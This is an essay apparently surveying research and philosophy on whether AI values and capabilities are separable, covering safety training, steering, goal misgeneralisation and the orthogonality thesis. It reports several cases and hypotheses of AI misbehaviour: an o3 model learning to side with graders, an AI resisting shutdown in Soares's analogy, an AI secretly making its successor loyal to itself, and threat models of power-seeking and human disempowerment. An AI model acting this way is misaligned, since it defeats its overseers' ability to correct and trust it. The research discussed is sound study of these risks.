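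The dataset that worked best came from DeepSeek's larger model, so its style was closer to that of the DeepSeek model than to that of IBM's. SFT trains a model to imitate reasoning from another source, while RL strengthens reasoning the model produced itself. Part of the tax may therefore come from imitation rather than from safety.

Other recent work finds little or no loss of capability even without RL. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the structure of models' reasoning, using SFT on only 1,000 examples, made them much safer, with good results on reasoning, summarising and other tasks. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) used a form of DPO that treats the reasoning and the answer as separate segments. Unsafe reasoning fell from 77.3% to 6.7% and unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.0%, and the model still reasoned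 as well as before. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. For all ten failures, the agents found methods that passed this check and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

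The check eliminated some methods, so designing one that avoids a loss of capabilities takes some skill. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check and improved the overall safety score, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, as the agents constantly did. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained a model on text it had written itself, which again suggests that imitating others is part of what reduces a model's capabilities.

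Chen and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That is very little data for such a change, although the early version had already had some alignment training.

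These results concern behaviour on tests, and not all of the ten failures are failures of values. A model that makes claims its source doesn't support may be careless rather than ill-intentioned. Passing the check shows only that any loss of skill was too small to detect on three tests. The team also didn't examine whether the improvements persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

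If training can teach good behaviour with little loss of skill, it might be storing that behaviour in a part of the network that skills don't use, which would make the behaviour structurally separable from them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. Then they trained the aligned models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

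Changes along the alignment directions affected behaviour more than equally large changes along random directions, whether the models were learning mathematics or harmful answers. If the directions had been specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful answers. The team also tested a possible defence on models trained on a mixture of the two. Deleting the part of the learned change that lay along the alignment directions made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics, and it was no more selective than deleting a random part. Changes along these directions seem to have large effects whatever the model is trained on.

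Li and Kasneci (2026) report a more encouraging result about activations in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. Steering a model towards an unrelated trait, such as self-awareness, can make it comply with more harmful requests. Li and Kasneci looked for a single direction to remove from the steering vector that would prevent this while keeping the intended effect. In one Qwen model, steering raised the success rate of attacks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and the corrected vector lowered it to 15.7%, below the rate without steering. The correction also made the model more cautious, which the search rewarded.

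The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Li and Kasneci separated one unwanted side effect from one steering vector, which doesn't require all of a model's safety to be in one place. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a region that holds safety in general and didn't find one, but they searched only for linear regions. Uncorrected steering vectors often have several side effects at once. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods and found that steering against made-up facts moved models' political views, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

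Most of this work measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is much narrower than measuring its values. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that safety training changes a network's layers in a characteristic pattern. Other researchers have traced refusals in some models to particular components. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that this makes some refusal behaviour modular, but doesn't mean that safety as a whole is a filter on top of the model.

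### Methods that try to enforce a separation

Developers don't have to wait for training to separate values from skills, because they can combine separately trained parts themselves. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, proposed *emulated fine-tuning*, which adds a small model's manners to a large model's knowledge. It needs a large pretrained model, a small pretrained model, and a version of the small one that has had post-training. For each possible next word,

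P(word) ∝ P_large(word) × P_small,tuned(word) / P_small(word)

The fraction shows how much post-training raised or lowered the small model's probability for that word. The symbol ∝ means the results must be divided by their total to add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| Next word | Large model | Small model | Small model, tuned | Product | Final probability |
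|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 9% |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 11% |

The large model has stored the facts but tends to answer with the year. The small model has been tuned to answer with a place but lacks the information to pick the right one. Combining the two models produces the answer "Paris".

Mitchell and colleagues tried this with three families of models and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Combining a large model's pretraining with a small model's post-training gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that came from using a large model for both. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the model that was post-trained. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) extends the idea so that developers can reuse the same fine-tuning on different pretrained models.

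Evidence that knowledge and manners are separate has to come from how well the combination works, because the formula can be written down for any pair of models. If the large and small models are the same, it just returns the tuned model. The combination works fairly well for facts and less well for helpfulness. It would probably work worst for difficult choices, because a small model that can't follow a contract dispute can't contribute a useful preference about how to settle it.

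A second approach is to do arithmetic on the weights. Developers subtract a model's weights before a stage of training from its weights after it, then add or remove some multiple of the difference. Liu and colleagues used this to weaken the last stage of training in their opinionated models. When that stage had reversed an earlier preference, weakening it made models switch back on about half of the questions (59% for those that had gone from Republican to Democratic, 48% for the others). When both stages had taught the same preference, at most 1% of answers switched. The later stage had apparently suppressed the earlier preference without erasing it. These figures cover only opinions, so they don't show whether the subtraction left the models' skills intact.

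Sun and colleagues intervene during training instead. At each step, they work out the change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and the change that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] r

For a network with just two weights, let the reasoning direction r be (1, 0) and the safety change s be (−1, 2). The safety change would lower the first weight, but improving reasoning requires raising it. Here s·r is −1 and |r|² is 1, so the corrected safety change s′ is (0, 2). It still raises the second weight but leaves the first unchanged. The paper reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights.

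The correction protects reasoning only for small steps, and only on the kinds of reasoning that r represents. If the conflict is severe, the correction also removes most of the safety lesson. Sun and colleagues deal with this by choosing the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. That keeps more of the safety lesson but leaves the skills most at risk with the least protection. The conflict can arise only if values and skills share weights.

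*Gradient routing* is a stricter method, in which the developer decides in advance which weights each kind of example may change. For instance, examples that teach values might change one part of the network, and examples that teach skills the rest. This controls where the network stores what it learns, but the parts still work together. The skills may come to rely on something the value part computes, and the values may depend on concepts in the skill part, as the diamond-making agent's goal depended on its model of physics.

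### Values from the first token

Some researchers teach values during pretraining, along with everything else, instead of in a separate step. Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion *tokens*, or pieces of text. For one model, about 1% of the data was added stories, articles and textbook chapters about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself, in a range of situations. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the added documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

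All the models then had identical SFT and DPO. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the added documents. So pretraining had already shaped the models' values. The added documents only described how AIs behave, but the model behaved that way when a prompt told it that it was an AI. A system that can take on a persona can learn values from descriptions of how such personas behave.

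The models with the added documents averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven tests of ability. Because pretraining is expensive, the team trained only one model of each kind, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a list of principles, and had another model comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents in the first person, as an assistant that holds those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training data. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end. They then gave all the models the same post-training.

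The model trained on the comments from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice most in moral dilemmas unlike any in its training. The model trained on them late put learning and creativity first, as did the model trained without comments. On dilemmas with a dangerous option, the early-trained model had an advantage of 19 percentage points over the late-trained one. In a pair of smaller models, the advantage was only about 4 points.

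Tice and colleagues had found much less difference. Their models ended up making bad choices 15.2% of the time when documents were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. The two studies added different material and used different tests, and the Tice team's test resembled its documents more closely. Late in training, it may be easier to teach a model how AIs behave in familiar kinds of situations than to change what it prioritizes in unfamiliar ones.

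Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can select a persona but can't install values that the model didn't learn in pretraining. This is consistent with the ease with which Liu and colleagues made models Republican or Democratic, because ordinary pretraining text contains many examples of both, so SFT only had to select one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) calls values *pre-train locked* if every less intensive method fails to change them, and it prescribes further pretraining for them.

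In the dilemmas with a dangerous option, the values the model learned early helped only if the assistant in the post-training examples talked like the one in the comments. Otherwise, the model had learned about a good character but didn't treat that character as itself.

The values also lasted better than the refusals. When the team disrupted the models' refusals, resistance to harmful requests collapsed in every model, but the models trained on the comments from the start still made the best choices in the dilemmas. Training in an ordinary skill had a similar effect. After the team trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, their compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%. They also followed the constitution less well and made worse choices, although the models with early comments kept their lead. Some of that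 decline may come from the test, because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter and the team had to score them differently.

When the team mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training, the models, including those pretrained without any comments, recovered most of what they had lost.

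## What the evidence does to the orthogonality thesis and arguments built on it

Values and capabilities are not fully separate in many of the brains and networks that researchers have examined. This does not refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which agents are possible, not how existing ones work. For the same reason, philosophers have mostly argued about it without experiments. The worry that a very capable AI could have terrible goals also depends on claims about training, which experiments can test.

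Bostrom's thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, already allows for exceptions such as a mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, admits that it is false if taken literally. An agent could hardly get anything done, for example, if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to look up. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For AIs that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals.

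Whether the thesis holds also depends on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in *any* environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in *some* environment. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a scenario that counts against the strong version. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures an AI that wants paperclips and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts its goal. Otherwise, it threatens to destroy the prisoner and every paperclip it comes across. The prisoner rewrites its goal because this will leave more paperclips.

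### A planner that accepts any goal

The main argument for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. The planner in the building with three rooms used the same formula wherever the reward was. Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of an AI that works like this, because a programmer can replace its goal without changing the rest.

Perfect planners such as AIXI also accept any reward signal, but no real computer could run them. Armstrong avoids this problem by imagining such a planner with the goal of getting the sand on an island counted, which has to design the best sand-counter that could exist in our world. Its design would be a highly intelligent agent with a silly goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must hold that the planner must fail, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build one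 must fail too.

Another of his arguments uses an *Oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose an engineer connects an Oracle to a much less intelligent system whose goal is to count sand. The second system queries the Oracle for the plan that would get the most sand counted, then carries it out. Together they form a superintelligent sand-counter. So anyone who rejects the thesis must also believe that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

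These arguments work by describing factored agents. They don't imply that training tends to produce such agents, and Millidge's point that full separation takes a lot of computation doesn't weaken them. They are more convincing against some proposed limits on an agent's goals than against others. It would be very odd if every superintelligence that people designed ended up with one of a few goals, even when its designers tried to prevent this. Armstrong grants that it is less odd to suppose that designers couldn't give a superintelligence some kinds of goal.

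### Whether intelligence reveals the right goal

A familiar objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that killing people is wrong and change its goal. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire would answer this, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He replies that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Understanding moral facts might also require some faculty that an excellent planner could lack.

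Häggström points out that the objection needs three claims to be true together: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but concedes that if they are, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably give up paperclips. People might still not be safe, because if pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral superintelligence might have reason to turn human bodies into something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

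Language models offer a little evidence about the third claim. Cho and colleagues found that even a small model's moral judgments agreed closely with people's, and Gilg and colleagues made a larger model prefer harmful tasks by prompting it to play someone cruel. So moral knowledge doesn't seem to guarantee that a network will act well, at least at present levels of intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, which could be a sign of convergence or a result of similar training.

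An agent deciding whether to change its goal also needs a standard for the decision. If it wants only paperclips, it will ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its current goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the agent couldn't use a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that the agent's goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal.

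The answer works best for an agent with one explicit goal. A person has many loosely held values and can use some to criticise others, and a language model might do the same. The outcome of such reflection will depend on the values it starts from.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but object to its use in the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. They say the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the first premise, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, which covers whatever people can do with their minds, including reflecting on their goals and revising them. In the second, it means *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at achieving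 a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program that only considers moves on the board is like the soldier, and it is harmless however well it plays. To be a threat, it would have to consider actions like robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could consider those actions couldn't also think that killing everyone is bad, or that some things matter more than Go.

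Häggström replies that it could, but that considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it. A superintelligent program could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would conclude that it isn't. Suppose the program considers whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false. If it means "causes suffering", the claim may well be true, but the program doesn't care about suffering.

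This seems right, and it applies to the general too. She could be brilliant at sacrificing battles to win the war without ever asking whether the war is just. Still, Müller and Cannon are right that the thesis is less obvious for agents that can revise their goals than for chess programs. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it appears.

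### Neither independent nor locked together

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects both the view that intelligence leads every agent to the same goal and a strong form of orthogonality that Taylor takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The strong form says that it is no harder to make an intelligent agent pursue a particular goal than the goal's own difficulty implies. Taylor puts this in terms of the length of a computer program:

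length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

Taylor thinks this is wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the agent's machinery. An agent that already understands the world through algebra needs little extra code for a goal about algebraic structures, so some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others.

Becoming more intelligent also tends to change an agent's values. For example, someone might prefer a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. If he owns the parrot, he will pay a little to swap it for the bicycle, a little more to swap that for the holiday, and more again to get the parrot back. A more intelligent agent would probably notice that it was paying to end up where it started, and change its preferences. An agent that understands the world better also has to restate its goals in new concepts,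 which can change what the goals refer to.

Taylor models such changes on *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. As the algorithm runs, it makes the probabilities more consistent with each other. This changes even the probabilities of statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, though these don't have to end up at any particular value. Taylor thinks that thinking similarly changes agents' values without leading every agent to the same values.

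The view that intelligence and values are partly linked fits the evidence from brains and networks better than complete independence does. But it is mainly an argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's version is weaker. An agent with an unnatural goal might need a longer program and still be possible. Taylor very roughly guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from being locked together, but admits it is unclear what question this answers. In a comment, Wei Dai points out that aligning AI matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values.

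Häggström describes a similar middle position, based on a suggestion from Armstrong. As AIs revise their goals, they might settle on one of a moderate number of final goals. Developers would then have to find out which of these are good and start the AI close enough to a good one.

### The risk argument

The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't predict that anyone will build a dangerous AI. The argument for that conclusion needs more premises:

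1. A highly capable system could have almost any goal.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goal that developers intend.
3. Skills can carry over to new situations where the intended goal does not.
4. So a highly capable system may pursue the wrong goal, and do it well.

The first premise requires values and capabilities to be separable in principle, and nothing more.

The second premise is about training, but it can be true whether or not values and skills are separable there. If they are separable, developers have to teach values as well as skills, and may teach the wrong values. If they aren't, learning a skill may shift a system's values in a direction nobody chose. The premise would fail only if learning a skill also reliably gave the system the *intended* goal.

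The third premise requires a skill to serve a goal other than the intended one. It doesn't require the system to store that goal separately from the skill. A habit of running to the right can contain both a skill and a goal, with no clear boundary between them, and still take an agent past whatever its trainers wanted it to reach. But a system that could outwit people in unfamiliar situations would need more flexibility than an agent with cached action values, and would probably be more like a planner.

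Even the full argument is far from enough to predict a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a longer version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which misaligned systems seek power over people and end up disempowering humanity. This version relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness. Misaligned values may also be harmless, as in an AI that is slightly too keen on people drinking green tea. The argument therefore depends on how far a system's values go wrong.

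### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known evidence for the second and third premises comes from small game-playing agents. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from ordinary failure because the agent keeps its skill, so the researchers could infer something about its goal from where it went, which they could not have done if it had fallen into the first pit.

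Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were common, and caused deforestation elsewhere. Mini and colleagues' maze-solving network made the same kind of mistake when it sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems. Any modern language model can explain why collecting keys is pointless if the chests stay shut. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on so that it could cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

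But knowing what people want is different from wanting it. After its training on insecure code, GPT-4o presumably still knew that people wouldn't like being enslaved by AI. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* predicts that capable models will understand their supervisors well, but raises the concern that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps good behaviour.

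Højmark and colleagues' test of OpenAI's o3 is the closest equivalent in language models to moving the coin in CoinRun. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, so a fairly capable model can also learn the wrong goal, or at least act as if it had.

The same examples can also teach different models different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which they trained models on invented documents about how the model is supposed to behave. Models trained on different documents could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values. This supports the second premise, because the examples alone didn't determine what the models learned. It also suggests a remedy, and the team used the method to reduce harmful behaviour in models acting as agents.

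The remedy has limits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such documents affected a model's behaviour on tests similar to the documents, but had less effect on less similar tests. In realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. OpenAI presents these as early results.

### Which generalises further

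Researchers disagree about what happens when a system becomes much more capable than it was in training. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicts that the system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. It argues that training keeps pushing a system towards general competence, because many different tasks reward the same ways of thinking accurately, but that no similarly strong pressure pushes its goal towards what people want.

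Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who had many surviving descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough at the time. When people became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let people shut it down, gets excellent results and concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable and works out that being shut down would get in the way of nearly anything it might want to do.

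Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want well before they can get it. A cautious system that isn't sure whether something is good can assume it's bad, but there is no equally simple rule for acting skilfully under uncertainty. Human writing is also full of discussion about values, so a network learns a lot about them by learning to predict text.

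Millidge adds that a *reward model*, the part that scores answers during training, is often only a small addition to a large language model. This is good evidence that values are easy to represent once a network has learned how the world works, but weaker evidence that they are easy to represent in general, because the large model has already learned most of what the reward model needs. Gilg and colleagues could use linear probes to read preferences from a network's activations for much the same reason.

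Soares and Millidge are partly discussing different questions. Most of Millidge's reasons concern a system's ability to *judge* what is good, whereas Soares is predicting what it will *try to do*. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions are little evidence about that. Millidge is also somewhat unsure how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act from habit, and warns that an agent trained hard to satisfy a reward model may learn to exploit the model's flaws.

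To support Millidge's conclusion, researchers would have to show that even in situations far from its training, a system's behaviour keeps matching the values it was taught. Minder and colleagues found some evidence of this: values taught early in pretraining carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas. To support Soares, researchers would have to see a system become much more capable and abandon values that had previously held up. The o3 result is some evidence for this, but o3 changed gradually, during training that gave it some reason to attend to graders. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without abandoning its values. He can't specify those levels in advance, so his prediction is difficult to test.

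Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks much depends on how far AI learns without supervision. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they come up with ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI that could do this in every field would keep giving itself options that nobody had considered when training it. Experiments would correct its mistaken theories but not its values.

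Byrnes replaces evolution with an invented designer, Ev, who gives early humans drives that lead them to reproduce. When she returns 100,000 years later, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. She would certainly be surprised, but people still eat and have children, so how pleased she is depends on exactly what she wanted. Unlike Ev, AI developers can watch what happens and step in. Millidge's optimism seems reasonable if people check each new idea an AI has, but Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he doubts they will be able to keep up.

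### Good and bad bundles

Evidence from language models suggests that training can spread both good and bad values. Emergent misalignment is the best-known bad case, while the comments that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining had broad good effects. If every value were separate, developers would have to teach each one, and a mistake about one would not affect the others. When values are linked, teaching one can improve others, but a mistake can also spread.

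Developers can't always contain those mistakes by adding good examples. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and preserving its alignment, and finds that mixing in alignment data was not enough to avoid it. Minder and colleagues had more success when they added safety examples to chemistry lessons, perhaps because a chemistry lesson doesn't suggest anything bad about the person giving it.

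Bundling probably also makes some strange goals less likely. A network that learned its values from human writing should resemble some sort of person more than a paperclip maximiser. This is only mildly reassuring, because people have written a great deal about cruel and murderous people, and the network could resemble one of them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence is absolutely separate from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence always has values built in. That may be true of organisms, but the values needn't be nice. A newly hatched cuckoo's senses and reflexes suit its own needs, and it uses them to push the other eggs out of the nest.

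The orthogonality thesis can hold even if values and capabilities aren't cleanly separated inside each agent. To refute it for chess, someone would have to show that a table of losing moves couldn't exist. Showing that a table of winning moves is hard to convert into one wouldn't be enough.

If capabilities and values affect each other, a system's competence is some evidence about its values, but whether it is evidence of good or bad values depends on how the system was trained. Greater capability might well go with more decency in models trained to be helpful assistants, but it might go with more ruthlessness in agents trained to satisfy a grader that is easy to fool.
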